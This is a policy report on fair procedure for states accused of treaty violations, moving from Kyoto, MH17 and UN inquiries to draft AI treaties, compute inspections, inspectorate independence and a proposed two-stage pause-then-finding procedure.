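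Croatia also objected to Tuomas Kuokkanen, an alternate member of the branch who had belonged to that EU delegation. He helped prepare the preliminary finding but did not take part in adopting it or in the final decision. This weakens Croatia's objection but does not fully answer it, because members who discuss a case together can influence one another before a vote. The compliance committee later said that states should raise such conflicts no later than the hearing.

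The governments did not decide the appeal at their next session. They asked the UNFCCC secretariat to explain the appeal rules, and that September it published *Procedural requirements and the scope and content of applicable law* (2011). The paper identifies a fair hearing by an impartial body, the right to be heard and reasoned decisions as the core of due process. It also finds that the rules may not have allowed Croatia's appeal. They covered decisions "relating to" a country's emissions target, which could mean only a failure to meet the target or also a dispute over how to calculate it.

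By then Croatia had withdrawn its appeal. Its government had decided to do so in June, the month it finished negotiating its entry to the EU, but the one-sentence withdrawal letter gives no reason (UNFCCC's *Withdrawal by Croatia of its appeal against a final decision* (2011)). In December Croatia accepted the reviewers' figures, and the branch restored its trading rights about six weeks later, on 8 February 2012 (UNFCCC's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2012)).

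The branch reached its decision in three months, but the appeal remained unresolved for a year and a half. A successful appeal would also have required the support of three-quarters of the governments voting, and they could only have sent the case back to the branch. The drafters sensibly wanted to keep politicians from rewriting technical decisions, but they also left a legal question about fair procedure to a political conference that met once a year. A small panel of judges could have answered that question sooner, with no more power than the conference had to change the emissions figures.

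### Russia's challenge to the MH17 decision

Accused states have a stronger right of appeal at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. A state that loses a dispute before the ICAO Council, which consists of 36 governments, can appeal to the International Court of Justice.

In March 2022 Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia before the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) over Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, which a missile had destroyed over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing all 298 people on board. The Council first ruled that it had jurisdiction and then considered the evidence (Australian Foreign Minister, *ICAO Council Decision on Jurisdiction in MH17 legal proceedings*). On 12 May 2025 it voted that Russia had broken international air law. ICAO (2025) called this its Council's first decision on the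 merits of a dispute between member states.

Russia appealed on 18 September 2025, objecting to the Council's jurisdiction, its findings of fact and what it called "fatal procedural violations", according to AP (2025). According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), Russia argues mainly that the aviation treaty does not apply during armed conflict. If that argument fails, it challenges the standard of proof, the handling of evidence and the decision to attribute the attack to Russia. Russia's foreign ministry called the outcome "pre-arranged", and Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, called the appeal "deplorable" (Australian Aviation's *Canberra slams Russia’s ‘deplorable’ MH17 appeal*).

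The Court has heard appeals from the Council before, but it has not had to review a finding like this one. In 1972 and 2020 it rejected complaints about the Council's procedure in disputes over jurisdiction. Those disputes raised questions of law, which the judges could answer even if the Council's procedure had been seriously flawed. The judges may now have to decide whether the Council's diplomats handled contested evidence fairly, and whether to re-examine that evidence themselves. Other courts have already tested much of it. A Dutch court convicted three men over the attack in 2022, and the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible in July 2025.

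The appeal was still pending that December, when Foysal counted the Court's aviation cases in *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction*. The Court took about two years to decide the appeals it ruled on in 2020, so a ruling on this one before late 2027 would be fairly quick.

The aviation treaty suspends a decision of this kind during an appeal, whereas the Kyoto rules kept a decision in force. Suspension protects an innocent state from penalties, but it also lets a guilty state delay them by appealing. It would often be fairer to leave the finding in force, marked as under appeal, and delay only the penalties that would be hard to reverse.

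### After a commission has disbanded

A state accused by a temporary UN commission has neither kind of appeal. Once the commission disbands, its former chair can only give interviews or write a newspaper article, as Richard Goldstone did. The Human Rights Council could order a new inquiry, but few governments would support one just to correct a date or a witness's account of which camp he was in.

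The International Court of Justice can reopen its own judgments only in narrow circumstances. Under Article 61 of its Statute, a state must present a newly discovered fact that could have been decisive. Neither the Court nor that state can have known the fact when the judgment was given, and the state's ignorance must not be due to negligence. The state must apply within six months of discovering the fact and within ten years of the judgment. These limits prevent a losing state from rearguing the same case indefinitely.

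The UN could adapt this test for commissions' reports. It could appoint a reviewer from outside the Council who would have access to the confidential files and could add a note to a report when someone proved a factual error. The reviewer would recommend reopening a finding only if new evidence might change it. Shin's retraction would have justified a note, but North Korea would still have had to answer the rest of the report.

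## How proposed AI agreements would handle an accusation

As of December 2026, states have not agreed on any limits to AI development that inspectors could enforce. A government accused of secretly training a dangerous AI system would therefore have no inspectors to clear it or council to hear its answer. Several researchers have drafted treaties that would change this, and their drafts can be judged by the same questions about fairness as older inquiries.

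The nearest thing to an AI treaty is the Framework Convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states. It opened for signature in September 2024 and requires states to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three by member states. The EU, which is not a member, ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). By the end of June, the Dutch government's treaty database listed no other ratifications (*Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*), and the Council of Europe counted 21 signatories.

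The convention would rarely cover a secret training run. It excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet in use, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Each state reports to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can help states settle a dispute amicably, but it has no inspectors and no express power to declare a violation. The procedure would therefore pose little risk to an accused government, but the government could not use it to clear its name.

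Other efforts are at an earlier stage. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two countries could use the channel to exchange accusations and denials, but someone would still have to investigate which were true. In November UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

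### The distillation dispute

The United States and China had a dispute of this kind in September 2026. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying the abilities of American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) since at least late 2024, partly through proxy services that made the requests hard to trace. They accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique but called this use of it malicious, and they thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it.

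On 9 September, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times. The spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. The foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears", according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). The exchange came before planned talks, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

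The two governments disagreed about the facts and the law. An investigator could probably settle the facts by comparing the American companies' records of requests with the Chinese companies' training data. Neither side is likely to hand its records to the other, so someone both sides trusted would have to make the comparison, as was the case with Iran's disputed nuclear documents. The legal disagreement is harder to resolve. The agencies complained that the companies had broken American firms' terms of use, but those terms bind customers, and breaking them does not by itself put a state in breach of any obligation.

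A security advisory is mainly meant to warn companies, and the agencies had no duty to hear China before issuing one. But they also publicly accused the Chinese government of probably knowing about the campaign, and it can learn very little from the word "likely" about the evidence it would have to rebut.

### A treaty with inspectors

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025) contains a draft treaty with a full procedure for handling accusations. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. They think superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, could cause human extinction.

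One proposed treaty would limit training runs, the long computations that create or improve an AI model. It would ban runs that take more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, or FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), and require inspectors' approval for runs above 10²² FLOP. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this rule would affect few individuals. The ban would cover runs of a size that developers have already carried out. DeepSeek-R1, an existing Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit.

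A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections. An Executive Council would approve challenge inspections, decide whether a member had broken the treaty and call for sanctions. At first, the council's only members would be the United States and China. It would make "proactive" decisions by consensus, and either member could veto any decision by the technical body.

### If the accused state is an ordinary member

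Suppose the United States suspects a secret training run in Brazil. Its satellites detect unusual heat from a warehouse, and an engineer tells the technical body that the building holds thousands of undeclared chips.

The United States notifies Brazil, the council and the head of the technical body. Brazil has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain. That is enough time if the government already knows what is in the warehouse. But if a private company owns the warehouse, Brazilian officials have only days to find the owner, get inside and identify the chips. The United States doesn't have to reveal the basis for its suspicion, so Brazil may spend those days answering the wrong point.

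If Brazil's explanation does not resolve the matter, the United States can ask for a challenge inspection. It needs "credible information" about dangerous AI activities, but the draft does not define "credible information". Both council members must also agree to the inspection, which gives Brazil some protection because China may refuse to support a weak American accusation. But Brazil has no vote and no right to attend the discussion, even if both powers want the inspection. The council chooses which other members, if any, to invite to take part.

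Once the council approves, Brazil must open the warehouse within 24 hours. During that time another member's officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. They could catch someone driving away with the chips but not stop someone inside from deleting files.

Brazil and the United States must both approve the inspectors, and the technical body keeps lists of acceptable names. This right of approval is the draft's clearest protection for an accused state, but it is also a way to obstruct an inspection, because the draft does not specify what happens if Brazil rejects everyone. Iran has used a similar right to turn away IAEA inspectors. A separate rule protects states from harassment by capping challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one member's territory.

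The inspectors tell the council only what is relevant to the treaty. The council can then ask for more documents and hold closed technical sessions before deciding whether Brazil broke the agreement. The draft sets no standard of proof for that decision and does not require the council to show Brazil a draft of its finding. It guarantees Brazil only one chance to respond, the explanation in the first five days, before the inspectors have made any findings.

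If the council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, require Brazil to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend that members use force. The draft has no rule on recusal, so the United States takes part in this decision even though it made the accusation. Brazil can't appeal. Scher and colleagues based their dispute procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention. They note that the Convention encourages states to take cases to the International Court of Justice where appropriate, but they did not include that step in their own article on disputes.

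### If the accused state sits on the council

Now suppose the warehouse is in China. China also has 36 hours to acknowledge the accusation and five days to explain, but then it can vote against being inspected. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Scher and colleagues say they modelled their inspections on that treaty, but they reversed this default, so one objection keeps the inspectors out.

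If inspectors were let in and found the chips, China could probably still block a finding against itself. The draft does not specify whether a finding counts as a "proactive" decision, which would require consensus. With only two members, the distinction hardly matters, because a majority vote would tie one to one. A recusal rule would not help, because it would leave the United States as the only judge of its own accusation. Scher and colleagues expect the council to grow, but under the consensus rule each new member could also block a finding.

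China would also see much more of the evidence than Brazil would, because the technical body must give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. The same article requires the body to protect whistleblowers' identities and disclose them only when strictly necessary. The draft does not settle which rule prevails if the engineer who reported the warehouse is Chinese. An accused power might therefore get something close to a defendant's access to the file, and be able to identify and arrest the witness.

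Scher and colleagues give a political reason for treating the United States and China differently. No agreement would work without both countries, and neither trusts the other, so each would use its own intelligence agencies to check compliance and reach its own conclusions. This is realistic, but it means that the formal procedure could fail in a dispute between the two countries with the most advanced AI. The accuser would then have to tolerate the suspected violation, leave the treaty or act alone.

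### Why the deadlines are so short

Scher and colleagues hope that a fast procedure will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before they use force. Their proposal allows five days for a clarification, compared with ten under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because AI develops so quickly. They think even five days may be too long.

Some arithmetic supports their concern. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second, but the table assumes half that speed because real training runs never use a chip's full capacity.

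| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours |

A company with 10,000 chips could start a training run and cross the training limit before its government had to explain anything. The limit on unmonitored chips is important because a cluster of 16 chips would need years to cross the training limit.

However, the deadlines apply mainly to the accused state. Brazil has to answer within days and open its warehouse within 24 hours, but the council has no deadline for approving the inspection or deciding whether there was a violation. A government that wanted to wait for a ruling would not know how long that would take.

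### From "credible evidence" to an air strike

Article XII of the draft would let any member take "Protective Actions", from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware, without waiting for a ruling. The member needs "credible evidence" that someone is trying to develop superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to. Its action must be necessary and proportionate, and the member should try measures such as sanctions first, except in urgent cases. It must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, but it need not publish its evidence.

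The draft also removes the need to prove what a secret training run was for, because members must assume that a developer who exceeds the limits without permission aimed to create superintelligence. This sensibly avoids arguments about intent, which is hard to prove, as the judges in the genocide cases found. But the assumption will often be wrong. Training a model at twice the limit would take half the computing power that DeepSeek-R1 needed, and that model was not a superintelligence.

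Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability, by a factor of three each year according to an estimate they cite. These are good reasons to stop an unauthorised run, but they don't show that the people running it wanted to build a superintelligence. The draft does not say whether Brazil could rebut the assumption by showing, for example, that the company had miscalculated the size of its run.

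The draft requires "credible information" for an inspection and "credible evidence" for an attack, but it defines neither phrase, so it is unclear how much more evidence a government needs for an attack. A member could attack based on evidence that the council had found unconvincing or had never seen.

Scher and colleagues hold that the world cannot allow anyone to create a superintelligence even once. If they are right about the danger, a fairly small chance of a secret project might justify a strike. But a mistaken attack on a nuclear-armed state could also kill millions, so a strike would still require good evidence.

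The council would review each attack afterwards and could penalise a member for an unnecessary or disproportionate one. If the United States had bombed the Brazilian warehouse, it would help judge its own attack and could probably block a finding against itself. The bombs might also have destroyed evidence that could have cleared Brazil. The treaty would commit Brazil not to retaliate against a justified attack, and the listed penalties do not include compensation for an unjustified one.

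Scher and colleagues argue that written rules for using force make abuse less likely. They have a point, because states already attack suspected weapons programmes without a treaty's permission, and the draft at least forbids them to use an attack as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government. But one precedent they cite, Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025, began the day after the IAEA's finding, and the right to correct an error is of little use to a state that can be attacked before exercising it.

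### The 2023 draft

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier proposal written at the AI company Conjecture, leaves most of the procedure to later negotiations. It also proposes an initial ban on systems that take more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop. Members would report to the UN Security Council anyone they suspected of building a highly dangerous system, and would investigate credible threats. They would set up a hotline between leaders and promise to negotiate rules for independent investigators and an agency to enforce the treaty. They would settle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they chose.

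In the Brazilian example, the United States could take its suspicion directly to the Security Council, where it has a veto and Brazil does not. Brazil would have no deadline, but also no guaranteed hearing. Unlike the 2025 draft, Miotti's text does not authorise members to attack one another, which makes it safer for an innocent state. But it would not help that state prove its innocence, because no agency would yet exist to inspect the warehouse and report what it found.

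The two governments could still create a commission of inquiry themselves. Miotti's article on disputes refers to Article 33 of the UN Charter, which lists inquiry as one of the peaceful ways to settle a dispute. The governments would first have to agree on who would investigate and what the investigators could examine, as Britain and Russia did after the Dogger Bank shooting.

### When the evidence is ambiguous

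Inspectors may well find something suspicious that doesn't prove a violation, such as undeclared chips in a warehouse with no record of what they had computed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests five responses to ambiguous findings, from the mildest to the most severe.

| Response | What it involves | Main cost to an innocent state |
|---|---|---|
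| Request for clarification | Asking the state to explain, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts | A little time |
| Focused investigation | Checking more of the suspect site's chips, computations and staff | Disruption |
| More intrusive verification | Getting more detailed test results and, in the end, reading the developer's code | Exposure of secrets |
| Precautionary pause | Having the state switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation | Lost income and services |
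| Partial penalty | Imposing part of a penalty, or imposing it with some probability | Punishment for something it did not do |

The more intrusive checks can also proceed in stages. An automated test might at first give inspectors only a yes or no, which reveals almost nothing about the model. If the answer is unclear, the test could reveal more, and then the developer's own employees could check the developer's declarations. Inspectors would read the code only if these steps failed. This would let an innocent state clear itself without immediately revealing its secrets.

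A pause would stop a dangerous run without requiring anyone to decide whether the state was guilty. If Brazil switched off the warehouse while inspectors watched, there would be much less reason to demand an answer in five days. The 2025 draft already requires members to switch off chips when the technical body can't verify how they are being used, but it does not give an accused state more time in return. A pause can't cover clusters that inspectors don't know about, and shutting down every known one could be very expensive.

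Partial penalties are harder to defend. Baker and colleagues suggest them because a state might otherwise get away with a serious violation by splitting it into several ambiguous ones. But faulty monitoring equipment could produce the same pattern, so repeated anomalies should lead to an inspection of the equipment before any penalty.

Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt or as a violation in itself. Either rule would be hard to apply to a council member under the 2025 draft. Brazil would break the treaty if it kept inspectors out after the council had approved their visit, but China could block the inspection by voting against it, which the treaty would allow.

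## Which protections could transfer to AI compliance bodies

Researchers have written far more about how to detect a secret training run than about how to treat the government accused of it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, stops at the detection of a violation and leaves the response to later work. Older inquiries have a long record on what should happen next, but some of it applies poorly to AI because a training run differs from a massacre or a chemical attack in ways that affect how fairly anyone can judge it.

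### What is different about an AI accusation

A training run may end before a long hearing does. This matters more when the treaty's limit is low. The November 2025 draft sets short deadlines because a large cluster could cross its low limit within days. Baker and colleagues propose monitoring much larger projects, which use thousands of chips for several months, so an inquiry could hear a full reply and still stop the run. A late decision is also harder to undo than in older inquiries, because a finished model is a file that its owner can copy to another country, while chemical weapons stay in a bunker until someone moves or destroys them.

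Chips also have both lawful and prohibited uses. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, contrast them with the nerve agent sarin, which has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Inspectors who find undeclared chips must still establish what they were used to compute. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think outside measurements such as power consumption will probably not show this if a determined state is hiding its work, though temporary access to the code would help.

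Better evidence may require the accused state to reveal its most valuable secret. Unlike a uranium sample, which does not give inspectors a bomb, a copy of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) gives them the whole model. The accuser will also want to protect its intelligence sources.

Finally, a state may be accused over something a company did. Under the general law of state responsibility, a government is responsible for the conduct of a company that acts on its instructions or under its control. Otherwise it is usually responsible only for its own failures, such as not enforcing a rule it had promised to enforce. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article that proposes holding states responsible for the AI agents they deploy, does not cover private companies' agents. A compliance body would need to find both that the run broke the limit and that the government ordered it,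 tolerated it or failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The body should also hear from the company, because the company holds the records and may be hiding them from its own government.

### How well each protection carries over

| Protection | Transfer to AI | Court-like protections | Lighter rules | Judgment by member states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Adapted: give it as inspectors secure the logs | Tell the state the full allegation | Tell it enough to get an explanation | Tell the state and the other members before a vote |
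| Reply | Adapted: a short reply at once, a full one later | Require it before any finding | Seek it as good method | Let members read it before they vote |
| Standard of proof | Adapted: lower for a pause than for a finding | Set a high standard for declaring a violation | Accept reasonable grounds if the report explains them | Let inspectors report their confidence and members decide |
| Impartiality | Unchanged in principle, but harder to staff | Have an outsider rule on recusal | Rely on disclosure and careful selection | Require it of inspectors, not of governments |
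| Access to evidence | Poor for weights and intelligence, good for logs | Show the state or its representative everything | Disclose what endangers nobody | Give members what the inspectors have |
| Correction | Nearly unchanged for findings, adapted for pauses | Allow an appeal to judges | Publish corrections | Hold another vote |

With notice, a state does not have to guess what it is accused of. Giving notice well before an AI inspection would be risky, because an operator can delete a training run's logs in minutes, whereas traces of sarin can remain at a site for weeks. The government should therefore learn the site, the dates and the rule at issue when inspectors secure the logs. Supporters of court-like protections could accept this, since the state would still know the allegation long before any finding.

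A right of reply lets the accused correct mistakes that only they can correct, and for AI some replies could be unusually easy to check. In what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a data centre records what its chips did and shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained to hide a violation. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, a total of 7.2 million chip-hours. At half their top speed, the chips would need about 560,000 chip-hours for a prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 95% of the total, only 360,000 chip-hours remain, which is too few, but if they can confirm only 90%, the remaining 720,000 are enough. A 5% gap over two months would also leave 720,000.

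Scher and Thiergart suggest checking such records by re-running part of the declared work in a data centre that all parties trust, which they call a tall order. Until such a centre exists, an innocent state may have to let inspectors see more than it would like.

A standard of proof is harder to apply when inspectors have less to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. Methods for examining the inside of an AI model do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive. A compliance body could therefore prove more easily that a training run used too much computation than that the resulting model was dangerous, and a fair treaty would define violations by what inspectors can measure.

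An AI compliance body could borrow the IAEA's practice of cross-checking evidence. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the agency compares what a state reports, what inspectors collect and what other sources show. The AI body could require evidence of a violation from two of these sources before making a finding.

The UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI warned in July 2026 that evidence about AI may become clear only when it is too late to act on it, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). That is a good reason to act early on weaker evidence, but not to announce a finding based on it.

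Access to evidence is the hardest protection to transfer. Supporters of court-like protections would want the accused state to be able to test the accuser's intelligence, while the accuser would want inspectors to open the state's model, and neither side is likely to agree. As in other fields, a trusted reviewer could read the closed file on the state's behalf. Logs are easier to handle than duplicate chemical samples because a digital copy is identical to the original, so both sides can keep one under seal. However, a copy would not show whether someone falsified the log before the inspectors arrived. For testimony, Baker and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers only when someone else can confirm their story, since payment might encourage false allegations. This would give some protection to a state that never learns who accused it.

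The procedures for correcting a finding need little change. An AI body could give reasons, publish corrections and allow an appeal, preferably to judges rather than to a political conference like the one that hears appeals under the Kyoto Protocol. But correcting a report would not compensate a company for weeks of idle chips, so the body would also need a fund for that. Correcting a mistaken clearance would not help much either if the developer had already finished and copied the model.

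### Who has inspected whom

An accused state also needs impartial inspectors, but arms control treaties have usually left inspection to the parties themselves. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, is the product of a two-day research sprint in April 2026 and examines 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements, using a database from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. In bilateral agreements, 95% of the mechanisms relied on the parties' own inspectors. These are distinct from institutional inspectors, who work for a body the treaty created or for an existing outside organisation.

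| Mechanisms | Parties' own inspectors | Institutional inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| In bilateral agreements | 58 | 3 |
| In multilateral agreements | 20 | 18 |
| All | 78 | 21 |
| For challenge verification | 4 | 9 |

Institutions were responsible for 9 of the 13 mechanisms that dealt with challenges, but only about a fifth of all mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues take this to suggest that an institution's credibility matters most when the parties disagree. They recommend that governments oversee AI companies through bilateral arrangements for now, while preparing for an international inspectorate.

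The counts are poor evidence about fairness. They cover mechanisms in treaties, not inspections that took place, and Baker and colleagues note that nobody has conducted a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Thirteen is also a small number. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that treaties with many members may use institutions simply because hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to organise, though they also think a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political. The counts don't show whether an accused state received notice, whether anyone considered its reply or whether the finding was right.

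*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), a more detailed study of the same database, has a similar gap. It scores agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensively they verify compliance, using factors such as the number of mechanisms, the depth of access and whether a state can refuse an inspection. The 1991 START I treaty on nuclear arms scored highest, at about 59. A treaty could score well without giving an accused state any chance to answer. A state's power to refuse an inspection lowers the score, even though it may protect an innocent state.

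Inspection by the parties can still be fair when it is reciprocal. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recall that 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Each side could expect the other to retaliate for unfair treatment. The United States and China might restrain each other in this way, but Brazil could not respond to an unfair search at home by sending inspectors to Texas, so it has a greater need for an institution.

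### Experts with industry ties

An AI inspectorate would have trouble finding experts with no stake in the industry. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Many inspectors could expect job offers from the companies they inspect.

The UN's scientific panel reviews research on non-military AI and has no enforcement powers, but critics have already raised objections to it that would also apply to an inspectorate. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests before and after appointment. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The resolution gives no one the power to rule on a conflict of interest. Oweke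 notes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the 40 members hold their main jobs at big American technology companies and that the panel's own officers must write its rules of procedure.

States have complained too. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Ukraine abstained and raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated.

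In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised the UN's scientific panel on AI in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* because it named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but did not give amounts, conditions or members' individual declarations. They said this was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel. They also pointed out that the panel relied heavily on developers' evidence while warning against relying on developers' assessments of their own systems. The UN answers in its *FAQ* that disclosure safeguards the members' impartiality and that it does not review or approve their findings. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the UN had acknowledged conflicts after his newspaper investigated the panel's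 links to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

The UN's Gaza inquiries had the same difficulty because conflicts of interest were disclosed but not ruled on. Tucker and colleagues propose a standing conflict-of-interest committee with recusal rules, and pooled funding so that no donor can be linked to a particular result. An AI inspectorate should adopt both before its first case.

An inspectorate would also need stricter limits on industry experts than a scientific panel does. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested allowing up to three experts with industry ties in each working group. That is reasonable for a review of published research, where the other members can correct a slanted reading. But when the inspectorate investigates one company, no inspector should come from a rival, because the rival would profit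 if the inspectorate shut the company down. Industry engineers could explain to inspectors how to read a log, but they should have no part in findings about their employer or its competitors.

### Should unusual computing activity trigger an inspection?

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose challenge inspections that start automatically, without a government's request. A new organisation would monitor electricity grids, chip exports, cloud services and data that operators volunteer, and an anomaly would trigger an inspection. They argue that governments tend not to request challenge inspections when a great power protects the violator.

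Automatic triggers would be fairer in some respects. They would take the decision away from an accuser with its own motives and apply one rule to every member. Under the November 2025 draft, they would also remove a great power's veto over inspections of its own territory.

But someone still has to decide what counts as unusual, and a system trained on American data centres might flag a lawful one in Brazil simply because it runs differently. States that volunteer more data could also attract more alarms than states that volunteer little. The number of alarms would also be a problem. If a network checked 2,000 data centres every day and wrongly flagged one check in 1,000, it would raise about 730 false alarms a year. The November 2025 draft allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country.

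Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave calibrating the triggers to later work. An alarm should at first lead only to a question or a remote check. Inspectors should visit if the answer is inadequate or if a separate source also points to a violation. The state also needs to hear which rule it may have broken, because an alarm shows only that something unusual happened.

### Analysis: a two-stage procedure

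The protections conflict mainly when a single decision must both stop a possible danger and declare a state guilty. A treaty could split these into two decisions. No existing treaty or draft contains the procedure in this table, and the deadlines are illustrative.

| | Stage one: protective measures | Stage two: public finding |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop a possible violation and keep the evidence | Decide whether the state broke the agreement |
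| Standard of proof | Reasonable suspicion | Clear and convincing evidence |
| Who decides | A judge on call, within 24 hours | A panel without nationals of the accuser or the accused |
| What the state receives | Immediate notice and a hearing within three days | The evidence, or a reviewer who reads it for the state, and a draft finding |
| Time limit | 14 days, renewable only on stronger evidence | 30 days to reply to the draft |
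| Outcome | Sealed logs and idle chips, with no public accusation | A reasoned finding, open to appeal, after which members choose any penalty |

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. An AI compliance body could adapt this by having each state accept a list of judges when it joins and not allowing it to withdraw consent once a case has begun.

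The threshold formula gives a standard of about 30% for a pause if missing a violation would do a little over twice as much harm as an unnecessary pause, and 75% for a finding if a false finding would do three times as much harm as a missed violation. Supporters of lighter rules would probably like the first stage, and supporters of court-like protections would recognise most of the protections in the second. Member states would no longer decide whether a violation occurred, but they would still control the penalty.

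A government can impose and lift a measure quickly. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from some of its models, and the company disabled them worldwide. According to Rudaw, a Kurdish news network, the order followed a report, which Anthropic disputed, that users could bypass the safeguards of the company's Fable 5 model to help find software vulnerabilities. The department lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards and worked with federal agencies.

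Tucker and colleagues object that officials imposed and reversed this 18-day suspension at their own discretion, without any statutory process. The case also shows that a measure can have wider effects than officials ordered, since American customers lost access too. A stage-one order should therefore specify what the state must do to end it, and it should expire on a fixed date unless someone renews it.

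### A false alarm

Suppose sensors flag the Brazilian warehouse, but its 10,000 chips are doing lawful work. The judge orders a pause, inspectors copy the logs, and the company accounts for 96% of its chip-hours. The inspectors check a sample and clear the warehouse on the third day. The pause costs about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour, the rental price Baker and colleagues use in one of their estimates. The fund repays the company, and nobody has publicly accused Brazil of wrongdoing.

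The result is worse if the company is innocent but keeps poor records. A full 14-day pause would cost about $6.7 million in computing time, and customers might leave. When the pause ended, the judge would have to release the chips unless inspectors had found stronger evidence. Missing records alone should not support a finding that Brazil allowed a prohibited run, though the panel could find a breach of a record-keeping rule if the treaty had one. The procedure would also fail to protect Brazil's reputation if an official leaked the order, and no rule can fully prevent leaks.

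### A run that is nearly finished

Suppose the run is real and has reached 90% of the limit when the alarm sounds. With 10,000 chips, the remaining 10% takes less than six hours, so a judge who has 24 hours to rule may rule too late. To prevent this, the treaty would have to let inspectors pause declared chips immediately and get the judge's approval within a day. A mistaken one-day pause at a site of this size would cost about $480,000.

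A late order matters less if the limit is as low as the one in the November 2025 draft, which developers have already exceeded without disaster. The last 10% of a three-month training run takes about nine days, which would give the judge time to act. If the developer has already finished the run, the order should seal the storage and cut the network connection to keep the weights from being copied elsewhere.

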